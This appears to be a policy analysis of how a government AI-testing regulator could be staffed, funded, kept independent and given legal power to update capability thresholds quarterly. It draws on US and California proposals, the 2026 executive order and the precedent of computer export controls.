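In spring 2026, IFP estimated that the US center would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a limited version. The larger sum includes $24.6 million for building tests and standards, and $13.7 million for running tests and following AI progress at home and abroad. Another $10.2 million would go to sharing findings, international standards and work with industry, and $3.5 million to bringing technical experts into government. The rest would cover leadership, support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing.

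IFP's unit costs closely match the total. A technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. IFP gave the headcount as 184 when it repeated the proposal in August, so personnel would cost $64.4 million. Adding 10% for other overhead gives $70.8 million. Outside contracts add 10% of that amount and computing adds 8%, which brings the sum to $83.6 million.

A regulator that reviews AI capabilities quarterly and replaces tests as they saturate would need most of its test builders permanently. IFP expects that the center could later move its builders to other work, because finished tests can run for many years before they need major updates. A few tests last that long, but METR's January task set and Zero Energy did not.

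Other estimates are in the same range or higher. IFP cites the America First Policy Institute's figure of $50 million to $100 million a year. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, estimates that a draft House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan implies roughly $100 million in funding. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up an enlarged center with its own high-security computing facilities.

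The cost depends more on whether a regulator needs such facilities than on the price of the tests. Khan points out that testers only run finished models, which is cheap compared with training them, and that experts and classified computing environments are scarcer than computing power. On that view, the computing budget in IFP's plan, about $5.7 million, seems sufficient for the tests, though it would not pay for a building secure enough to hold a company's unreleased model. Spread over 192 evaluations a year, the budget would allow nearly $30,000 for each, enough to cover the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy 14 times.

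IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as the UK does. This is a weak argument for a larger center, because a test costs the same in a large country as in a small one.

### How many testers a quarterly review needs

Suppose six developers each have two new models a quarter, and the regulator tests every model in four risk areas. That makes 48 evaluations, or 192 person-weeks of work if each takes four person-weeks. A tester who spends 70% of a thirteen-week quarter on testing supplies 9.1 weeks, so the regulator needs 192 / 9.1, or about 21 testers. All these inputs are assumptions, and the table shows how much each one matters.

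| Change to the assumptions | Evaluations | Person-weeks | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 192 | 21 |
| One model per developer | 24 | 96 | 11 |
| Three models per developer | 72 | 288 | 32 |
| Ten developers | 80 | 320 | 35 |
| Two person-weeks per evaluation | 48 | 96 | 11 |
| Eight person-weeks per evaluation | 48 | 384 | 42 |
| Half of testers' time spent on testing | 48 | 192 | 30 |
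| One model per developer and two person-weeks | 24 | 48 | 5 |
| Three models, eight person-weeks and half of testers' time | 72 | 576 | 89 |

The number of person-weeks each evaluation needs is the hardest figure to estimate. A set of multiple-choice questions with automatic scoring might take a few days. A cyber range takes much longer, because staff have to adapt the tools to a new model and read the logs of runs that can last 40 hours. IFP warns that evaluators may have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. AI agents could reduce this work.

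The estimate also spreads the work evenly over the quarter, but in the thirteen-week calendar the testers run and check everything in weeks 5 to 8. Fitting 192 person-weeks into those four weeks would take 48 people doing nothing else. The regulator would need fewer people if it tested each model as it came out, but some scores would then be nearly three months old when officials used them.

The estimate of 21 testers leaves out the people who build tests, protect confidential models, handle legal work and manage the office. IFP's plan spends 1.8 times as much on building tests and standards as on running tests and following the field, which suggests about 38 builders for 21 testers. IFP also allows for one manager or support employee for every six technical staff. The number of lawyers and security specialists, ten, is a guess. Each employee adds about $454,000 a year to the cost, including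 overhead, contracts and computing at IFP's rates.

| | Smallest case | Starting case | Largest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 5 | 21 | 89 |
| Test builders | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Management and support | 7 | 10 | 21 |
| Law and security | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total staff | 60 | 79 | 158 |
| Cost per year | $27 million | $36 million | $72 million |

The number of builders stays the same because one test serves every model, so even the smallest case costs $27 million, about what the administration requested for the US center in fiscal 2027. Quarterly reviews would take all of that money, leaving nothing for the center's work on foreign AI or international standards. In the starting case, the reviews would cost less than half of IFP's $84 million, so a center with that budget could do them alongside its other duties. These totals exclude any new secure facility.

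### Employees, contractors and evaluators inside companies

At IFP's rates, an employee's week of testing costs about $9,600 in salary and benefits, so a four-week evaluation costs about $38,000. Employees can work with classified information, remember why last quarter's team made its choices, and don't have to please a client. The main difficulty is hiring them. The salary in IFP's plan is already at the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and IFP expects senior researchers to need special pay authority. Khan notes that the flexible hiring rules the government used for its semiconductor program would speed up recruitment but would not close the pay gap with industry.

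An existing contractor such as Irregular can start a cyber evaluation long before a new agency could recruit its own team. If a contractor charged 50% more than the in-house cost, or about $58,000 per evaluation, employees would be cheaper unless they were idle more than a third of the time. Contracting therefore makes most sense for weeks 5 to 8 and for specialties the regulator rarely needs.

Licensing private evaluators to do the whole job would take longer, because the government would first have to write standards and certify firms. Khan doubts this is worthwhile. The US government certifies private assessors for cloud computing services because there are too many services for officials to assess themselves. But there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers might be faster and more independent. The argument is weaker if each developer has many model versions to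 test, and Khan accepts that a mixed system could be reasonable.

An auditor's independence also depends on who pays it. If a developer hires its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the contract. Khan mentions independent selection and rotation as standard remedies. A regulator could charge all developers a fee, choose the auditor and assign a different one each year.

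Placing evaluators inside companies is the fastest way to learn about unreleased models. IFP wants the US center to send its own staff into frontier companies, where they could follow research projects, internal use of models and attitudes to risk. Two people at each of six companies would cost about $4.2 million a year. These staff could settle access and security questions before a review began, saving much of weeks 1 to 4. But the company would still control what they saw, and they might come to share its assumptions. Good access also doesn't guarantee a useful public report, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show.

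A sensible regulator would probably use all three. Its own employees would choose the tests and handle any model near a threshold, contractors would help in busy weeks, and the people inside companies would warn of models about to cross a threshold. The people inside companies should run the same tests as everyone else, or the regulator won't be able to compare companies.

### Depending on the companies being measured

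In both the UK and the US, companies give testers early access voluntarily. The US executive order of June 2, 2026 kept that arrangement. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that a classified benchmarking process will designate some models as "covered". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. That is about as long as the review calendar allows for running and checking tests, so it would be enough only if the tests were ready and the parties had already agreed on security terms.

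A developer that expects an unwelcome result can refuse access. Access can be uneven within a government. IFP notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend critical infrastructure, still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks after its release. A regulator without a right of access can test the public version of a model or download one with open weights, but it can't require a company to turn off the safeguards. It also may not know that the company is already using a more capable model internally.

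Dependence on companies for tests is harder to notice. In June, OpenAI proposed that the US center develop methods with the developers and use measurements they supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improving AI "defines what counts as dangerous". A company could help design an accurate test and still gain from it, for instance by steering the center toward skills at which its own models are weak. Khan accepts that some help is unavoidable but wants the center to publish its methods, get independent validation and keep the final say. For a quarterly review, the regulator should also ask several companies for test ideas and disclose which ideas it used.

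Many of the people who can do this work have worked for AI companies or will later. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. These moves give governments knowledge they couldn't get otherwise, but a tester who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to challenge it. Khan recommends rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules would also make hiring harder, since a tester barred from joining any AI company for two years would want higher pay or might not apply.

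IFP also wants the center to sign contracts with frontier companies to support priority safety and security work, for example by subsidizing computing power for their alignment teams. A body that decides whether a model crosses a legal threshold shouldn't also fund the model's developer. The research may still be worth funding, and another agency could sign those contracts.

### Methods that don't exist yet

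Khan mainly criticizes OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A blueprint for a federal framework*, which proposes mandatory federal evaluations before release, yearly outside audits and a single national framework to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan objects that the framework relies on evaluation methods, definitions and certified assessors that don't exist and would take several years to build. Loss of control and recursive self-improvement have no accepted measurements, and the blueprint never defines "severe risk". Agreeing on definitions can be slow. Four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

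Congress could abolish state rules in a single vote, but the center would need years to prepare the replacement, and neither system would work in the meantime. OpenAI proposes phasing in the center's responsibilities and making evaluations mandatory only once the center has enough expertise and capacity. It doesn't clearly say that state laws would stay in force until then.

Khan also criticizes OpenAI's plan for letting a developer release a model without penalty if the center misses its evaluation deadline. The center could not block a release under the plan. An office with 10 testers instead of 21 would finish about 23 of the 48 evaluations in a quarter, and developers could release the remaining models untested. Khan would either match funding to the number of evaluations or give the center a limited extension.

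The claim that methods don't exist is strongest for self-improvement and loss of control. For example, METR's estimate of the research speedup at Anthropic is still very rough. AISI's cyber ranges already give useful results, although governments and companies have not agreed to use them as a standard. DualChem, which appeared four months after Khan's analysis, provides part of what is needed for chemistry. A regulator could begin quarterly reviews with hacking and chemistry, publish experimental measures of AI research ability alongside them, and wait to attach legal duties to the experimental measures.

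### What happened to the US center in June 2026

A week after the June executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the center. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that officials had directed the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a growing debate in Washington over who should assess powerful models.

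Senator Ted Budd objected on June 30. In a statement from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), he asked two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios, to let the center publish where possible. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) credits the center with showing the public how leading Chinese models compare with American ones. Budd is a Republican, so his objection is hard to dismiss as partisan opposition to the president.

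The center's leadership was also unstable. The Associated Press reports that the government hired a director in April and fired that person within days. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported in July that the successor had resigned after three months and that NIST's head, Arvind Raman, would serve as acting director. A quarterly review starting in early April would have had two directors before it finished, and the next review would have had a third within weeks.

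Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited those two to co-manage the center, so the White House was involved before the June order. In November, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

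Much of this comes from anonymous officials, and the pause was partial. NIST lists the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, a week after the reported order. The center's DualChem benchmark followed in October, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on its draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people with a task. The restrictions seem to have mainly affected reports about leading American models, the reports a regulator would need most.

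The center may still have tested those models and given the results to other officials, so it may not have lost the ability to test. But developers can't challenge a score they never see, and outsiders can't tell whether officials softened a finding to please a company or the president. Some people quoted by the Associated Press think moving closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

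A larger budget alone would not have prevented any of this. The center would be harder to silence if Congress gave its director a fixed term and required it to publish scores by a set date, with a narrow exception for dangerous details. OpenAI also wants Congress to make the center permanent, but would have its director report to a cabinet-level official. That would protect the center only as long as the official supported it. The UK institute has a budget plan to 2030, but it belongs to a government department, and a minister who disliked its findings could probably restrict it too.

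## Legal power to change a measure within a quarter

Even a well-funded and independent regulator can replace a measure only as fast as the law allows. The earlier estimates assumed one month between a decision and the day it binds developers. Few legal procedures are that fast, and the fast ones usually either produce non-binding measures or allow only a narrow kind of change.

### How long each legal form takes

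Congress can pass a statute in days if nearly everyone agrees, but state laws usually involve delays. A California committee normally can't hear a bill until 30 days after its introduction, and an ordinary statute takes effect on January 1 of the following year. A bill with an urgency clause takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect nine months after the governor signed it, and the Illinois law takes effect six months after signing.

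Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency that wants to issue a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the significant ones, and publish the final rule with its reasons at least 30 days before it takes effect. The act sets no minimum comment period. If the agency allows 30 days for comments, which is short, and answers them in another 30, the rule can take effect 90 days after the proposal.

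Important rules take longer. The White House's regulatory office can spend up to 90 days reviewing the proposal and another 90 reviewing the final rule. A major rule, generally one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year, can't take effect for 60 days. With 60 days for public comments and 60 for the agency to answer them, the total can reach 360 days. A threshold that decides which companies must slow down their research would almost certainly be major.

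The act lets an agency skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts read this exception narrowly, and a regulator that invoked it every quarter would struggle to argue that each change was unexpected. Rules on military and foreign affairs are fully exempt. A rule that relieves a restriction doesn't need the 30-day wait, so an agency can raise a threshold somewhat faster than it can lower one.

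An agency can publish guidance the day it is finished, without a comment period, but guidance isn't binding. The agency could use it to recommend new tests or explain how it interprets a phrase like "materially more capable". If officials treat the guidance as binding, a court can strike it down as a rule issued without public comment.

In the EU, Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act. Under Article 97, the Commission must first consult national experts, and it usually also publishes the draft for four weeks of feedback. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The act can enter into force sooner only if both say they won't object, so the objection period alone normally fills a quarter. The Commission can also designate a single model as posing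 systemic risk, even below 10^25 FLOP, without the three-month wait. It could therefore deal with the worst gaps in an outdated threshold one model at a time.

A legislature can also write a technical list into a law and give an agency a special procedure for updating it. Under US drug law, the Drug Enforcement Administration can place a new drug under temporary control 30 days after publishing a notice. The order lasts two years and can be extended by one year while the slower permanent procedure runs. An AI law could let a regulator add a test or move a threshold in the same way.

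The last column of this table is the sum of the three months between reviews, the review calendar's seven weeks from first test to decision, and the time the legal steps take.

| Legal form | Steps after the regulator decides | Time | Oldest evidence in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| State statute | From signature to effect in Illinois and New York | 6 and 9 months | At least 10.6 and 13.6 months |
| Ordinary US rule | Comments, answers, 30-day wait | 3 months | 7.6 months |
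| Major US rule | The same, with both White House reviews at full length | 12 months | 16.4 months |
| EU delegated act | Feedback, then objection period | 4 months, or 7 if extended | 8.6 or 11.6 months |
| Temporary listing, as in drug law | 30-day notice | 1 month | 5.6 months |
| Guidance | Publication | Same day | 4.6 months, but not binding |

If the legal steps take longer than a quarter, a regulator can still decide on changes every quarter, but it will have several in progress at once. The Commission, for example, would be drafting its next delegated act while Parliament was still considering the last one, and developers would have to keep track of both.

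### Tying a threshold to an outside index

US law makes it difficult for a legislature to avoid these delays by relying on an index that an outside organization updates. For example, a statute might cover every model that scores above 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index "as updated by Epoch AI", so that the measure would stay current without any official action.

A federal agency can make a private document part of a rule, but only in a specific edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved. Later editions don't apply until the agency amends the rule. A regulator that had adopted the ECI in October 2026 would have had to amend its rule to use Epoch AI's Bayesian version in November.

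Congress could override this restriction by statute, but the statute would face a constitutional restriction. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set binding wages and hours for their competitors. The Court has since allowed private bodies to make proposals and calculations as long as a government agency keeps control of the decision. Many state courts are wary of laws that adopt future versions of a private standard. In the EU, the *Meroni* doctrine of 1958 limits the delegation of discretionary powers to outside bodies.

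These limits have a practical purpose, because if a private group's statistical correction brings a company under a legal duty, an official has to be ready to defend the change in court.

Regulators can lawfully do something close to changing a measure within a quarter. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) changes a binding number, the share of certain revenues that telecom companies must pay toward subsidized phone and internet service. A private administrator estimates the program's costs 60 days before the quarter begins. The FCC then publishes the resulting rate, which becomes final if the agency takes no action within 14 days. The Supreme Court upheld this system in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025, partly because the FCC has final authority over the administrator's figures.

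An AI regulator could similarly use one full rulemaking to set the abilities it measures, the method for linking old and new tests, and the conditions for retiring a test. Each quarter, it would publish the new scores and test list, then confirm them two weeks later. The evidence in force would never be older than about five months. The comparison is limited because the FCC's rate is essentially costs divided by revenues, while choosing between a hacking test and a chemistry test requires judgment. The quarterly notice would be suitable for replacing a saturated test with a harder one of the same kind. Measuring a new ability, or moving the threshold by more than a set amount, should require a full rulemaking.

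### Executive Order 14409

President Trump set up a capability measure in June 2026 without using any of these procedures. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to "develop and maintain" a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, makes this determination after consulting other officials.

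A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't authorize any mandatory license or permit, and it gives nobody a right to sue.

The order requires updates to the measure only through the word "maintain". It sets no review interval, names no event that would trigger a review and requires no report on changes. The NSA could revise the threshold every week or leave it unchanged for years, and the public would have no way to tell.

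The White House completed the voluntary framework for developers by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Sixty days is a month less than the quickest ordinary rule in the table above took. The order could move this fast because it is an executive act that doesn't bind developers, and because the government keeps the threshold secret and so takes no public comments on it. Just Security, a legal forum, points out that the president would have needed a new law or authority from an existing statute to make the system mandatory, and the order invokes no such statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or the criteria prove narrow. The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks participation may still become a standard that companies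 feel they have to meet.

Some of the framework has leaked. According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A relative term like "state of the art" keeps up with progress by itself, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities does, but developers can't easily predict whether it will apply to their models. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Late submission makes the results more accurate, because the model won't change much afterwards, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem.

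Export controls give the government a faster binding tool for individual models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government imposed them on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, which effectively took the models off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Anthropic could not have predicted this from any public threshold.

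The main criticism of the order's design, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The order is ambiguous about the second role, since "such a determination" could refer to the threshold alone. Ropes & Gray also read it as giving the director the final decision on each model.

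The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and staff with clearances, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would separately publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The plan would help more against technical mistakes and pressure from companies than against political pressure, because the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, would choose the assessors. The outside assessment would also take up part of a 30-day window.

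Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests that officials could keep the detailed tests classified but publish a compute or capability screen, updated over time, so that developers know whether to expect a review. This would better suit regular reviews, because a regulator could revise the screen each quarter without revealing any test questions.

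Keeping the tests secret is reasonable because it stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Hickok (2026) accepts this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, a critical essay, but objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role, although either would allow a check on the process without exposing the tests. The case for hiding the framework is weaker, since the order never says it is classified. A White House official told Axios only that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything unclassified. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, described it as a licensing system in practice.

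### California's yearly review and SB 27

California's SB 53 is far more open than the federal order but much slower. The Department of Technology's first assessment is due on January 1, 2027. If lawmakers acted on it that year through an ordinary bill, the new definitions would take effect on January 1, 2028, a year after the recommendation.

California had considered a quicker method in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, one version of the bill would have let a new state office update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027.

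On December 7, 2026, before the first assessment was due, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 to amend the law. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that it would cut the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. That could cover models that fall below the present threshold because Anthropic and others now train more efficiently. The Legislature can start work on the bill in January.

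Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, would give a state office direct power over the pace of AI development. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes two limits that would start on April 1, 2027. One caps the share of computing power that a very large developer may use for frontier AI research. The other sets how long the developer must wait after last changing a model's weights before using that model to automate frontier research. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing power for safety.

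The bill would produce some of the information needed for frequent adjustments. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* says developers would have to publish monthly reports on their use of computing power, and Lifland and colleagues say the reports would also cover model capabilities and surveys of employees. But the bill requires independent verification only from October 2028, and the office could not audit companies before then, so for its first 15 months it would have to set limits largely from the companies' own figures. Developers could also choose how to count operations, so each could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.

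Lifland and colleagues support the bill but worry about its exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 operations, because a company could use such models for its research. If compute efficiency improves sixfold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, a new model trained with just under 10^25 operations would match one trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations nine months earlier. Even a nine-month wait on larger models would then have little effect. If the Legislature fixes the exemption in the statute, the office could not close this gap even by tightening every other limit each quarter.

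The April date is ambitious because an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. To meet it, SB 27 would need an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in both houses. Newsom plans to issue an executive order to start the administrative work before bills like this one pass, which could save the office some months.

State rulemaking could also slow the office's later adjustments. An ordinary California regulation needs 45 days for comments and up to 30 working days of legal review. It then normally takes effect on the first day of the next January, April, July or October, if it is filed at least a month before that date. If the office proposed a new limit on February 15, comments would close on April 1, the office might need two weeks to answer them, and the legal review could last until the end of May. The limit would take effect on July 1, four and a half months after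 the proposal. Emergency regulations can take effect within about three weeks but normally lapse after 180 days. If lawmakers want quarterly adjustments, they should put a short procedure and a maximum change per quarter in the bill.

Congress could override state laws on AI model development. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would do so for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it.

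### What happened with computer export controls

The US government faced a similar problem with export controls on powerful computers. For years it set the limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and ordinary machines kept exceeding them. In the early 1990s, officials defined a supercomputer as a machine above 195 MTOPS. They raised the figure to 1,500 in 1994, and by the end of the decade many ordinary PCs were faster than the original limit.

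The government sorted countries into tiers, each with its own limits. The table tracks the main limits for Tier 3, which included China and Russia.

| Date | Change for Tier 3 | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1999 | Civilian buyers: 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS | At once |
| Summer 1999 | Advance notice to the government: 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS | About 180 days after a report to Congress |
| March 2000 | Civilian buyers: 20,000 MTOPS | On publication |
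| October 2000 | Civilian buyers: 28,000 MTOPS | The matching advance-notice change waited until February 2001 |
| 2002 | License threshold: 190,000 MTOPS | |
| April 2006 | New metric, with a main limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops | |

The Commerce Department's rule *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* gives the 1999 figures, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) gives the March 2000 limits. The Bureau raised the limits again that October, so officials quadrupled the civilian limit in about 15 months, with roughly seven months between changes. They could work this quickly because export rules largely fall under the exception for military and foreign affairs, and the March 2000 limits took effect the day they were published.

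The notification rule, which Congress controlled, changed more slowly. A 1998 defense act required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above a certain speed to Tier 3 countries. The president could raise that level but had to report to Congress and wait 180 days, so it lagged behind the licensing limit. From the summer of 1999, a company could sell a computer of up to 12,300 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a Tier 3 country without a license. But it had to give advance notice for anything above 2,000 MTOPS until early 2000, when the notification level rose to 6,500. The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) records that the waiting period also delayed the next round of changes. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

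At the newest doubling time, the best AI time horizon would grow about threefold during a 180-day wait. A waiting period can also outlast the problem it was written to address. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* shows that in 2016 the president was still reporting to Congress under the same 1998 act before raising a computer threshold.

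Raising the MTOPS threshold eventually stopped being enough, and regulators replaced the measure. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS was hard to calculate and ranked machines poorly after large changes in chips and computer design. Buyers could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster. The Defense and Energy Departments studied the problem in 2004, and the president told Congress about a new formula in February 2006. GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006) reports that the president thought the formula better separated specially built machines from readily available ones. The rule followed in April, about two years after the study.

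When officials switched from MTOPS to weighted teraflops, they also relaxed a threshold. Two of the old limits, 190,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, became 0.75 and 0.0055 weighted teraflops, so the higher limit went from about 7 times the lower one to 136 times. If a regulator did this with an AI index, it would be hard to tell how much of the change was technical. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) had to correct four errors in the rule eight days later, and its *Corrections to Rule that Implemented the New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2007) fixed more the following March. A regulator that replaced its whole measure every quarter would have little time to find such mistakes.

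Public consultation took time even when nobody disagreed. When the Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether to change a 33,000-MTOPS limit for exports of computer technology and software, it received four comments, all in favor of changing it. It then published a proposal in October 2003 and asked for comments again.

The precedent supports letting an agency change a threshold quickly while giving it much more time to replace the measure the threshold is based on. But the changes to the computer limits mostly relaxed them, which exporters welcomed. An AI regulator may have to tighten a threshold when developers learn to do more with less compute, and the affected companies would have strong reason to sue. Exporters could also calculate a computer's speed from its design before selling it, whereas an AI developer can't be sure of a model's score until it has trained the model. A domestic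 AI regulator also couldn't count on the foreign affairs exception, so Congress would have to write an equally fast procedure into the law.

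## Keeping requirements predictable for developers

If Congress gave a regulator a fast enough procedure, the regulator could tighten a threshold four times a year, and developers would have to plan for that. The burden would depend less on the number of reviews than on how often they lead to changes and how far ahead companies can predict those changes.

### What frequent changes cost

Suppose a regulator replaces one test and asks each developer to run the new one on every model it sells. The earlier staffing estimate used four person-weeks per model, so a company with five models would need 20 person-weeks. That work would cost about $192,000 at IFP's rates for government staff, and more at AI companies, which pay more. Delaying a release can cost far more. If a new model would add $100 million to a company's revenue each quarter, holding it back for four weeks would cost about $31 million,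 or 160 times the $192,000. Companies therefore have more reason to worry about the timing of a change than about the extra work.

A new test takes up a larger share of a small firm's staff time. A company with one model and 30 employees would spend 1% of its staff time that quarter on the test, while a company with five models and 3,000 employees would spend 0.05%. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends trying to spare smaller developers when deciding which ones must analyze their risks. It also suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so that not every release needs its own. Exempting low-revenue firms, as California does for its heavier duties, means a small company doesn't have to check every quarter whether a changing capability threshold now covers it. But it also exempts a small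 company that builds a very capable model.

The effect on planning is harder to measure. A company that takes nine months to go from a training plan to a release will go through three quarterly reviews. It has to choose the size of the run, the safeguards and the launch date before it knows the final threshold, so it may build safeguards it doesn't need or deliberately keep its model below the expected threshold. Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion, in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016), found that American companies invest less when policy is uncertain, and that the effect is stronger where investments are hard to reverse. Data centers and training runs are hard to reverse. Uncertainty has not visibly stopped the industry, though. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion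 of bonds this year, while American AI policy has been changing every few months. These companies might have invested more under settled rules, and smaller firms can't borrow on that scale.

Anthropic provides the most direct evidence from a developer about a quarterly cycle. It began with a three-month testing interval in 2023. In October 2024, it disclosed on its policy updates page that it had finished its latest round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought the extra days had produced better elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It had also found that testing every three months left its teams less time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

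That should discourage a regulator from making developers repeat a full set of tests every quarter. It matters less if the regulator's own staff run the tests, as in the thirteen-week calendar, because the developer then mostly provides access and checks the results. AI agents can also do more of the work now than they could in 2024.

### What it costs to leave a rule alone

A fixed threshold is easy to plan around, but its effects still change. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the states' compute threshold because the company trains efficiently. A rival that needs more compute for an equally capable model would face the full set of duties, so the fixed threshold penalizes the less efficient company without making anyone safer.

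Waiting also makes the eventual correction larger. California's AB 1 would cut the compute threshold tenfold in one step. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that training efficiency improves sixfold a year, which would give developers a tenfold gain in about 15 months. Five quarterly cuts of 37% would lower the threshold by the same amount, and a company could plan for each of them. A single cut might subject a model to different duties from those that applied when the company trained it.

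Officials who lack a suitable rule may also improvise, as the US government did in June with its export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Developers can probably cope more easily with a small scheduled change than with officials suddenly working around an old rule.

### How often Anthropic changes its own rules

Developers revise their own policies faster than any regulator has proposed to revise a law. Anthropic published four updates to its policy in the 134 days after version 3.0.

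| Version | In effect from | Days since previous version | Change to capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 | Replaced two levels of automated AI research with one, among other changes |
| 3.1 | April 2 | 37 | Clarified what "doubling" the rate of AI progress means |
| 3.2 | April 29 | 27 | None |
| 3.3 | May 26 | 27 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
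| 3.4 | July 8 | 43 | Revised the threshold for automated research again |

Anthropic can tolerate this pace because it writes, interprets and complies with the policy itself. Its staff know about a change long before it applies, so the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Many of the edits also only clarified wording. A regulator that changed binding duties every month or so, without notice, would cause developers much more trouble.

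Quick revision can also leave the public less certain of what a company will do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the February rewrite dropped language implying that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It also moved protection against governments stealing model weights from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company won't follow, but they report that some people lost trust in its commitments. A regulator that often relaxes its rules could lose trust the same way.

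### Why preset levels proved ambiguous

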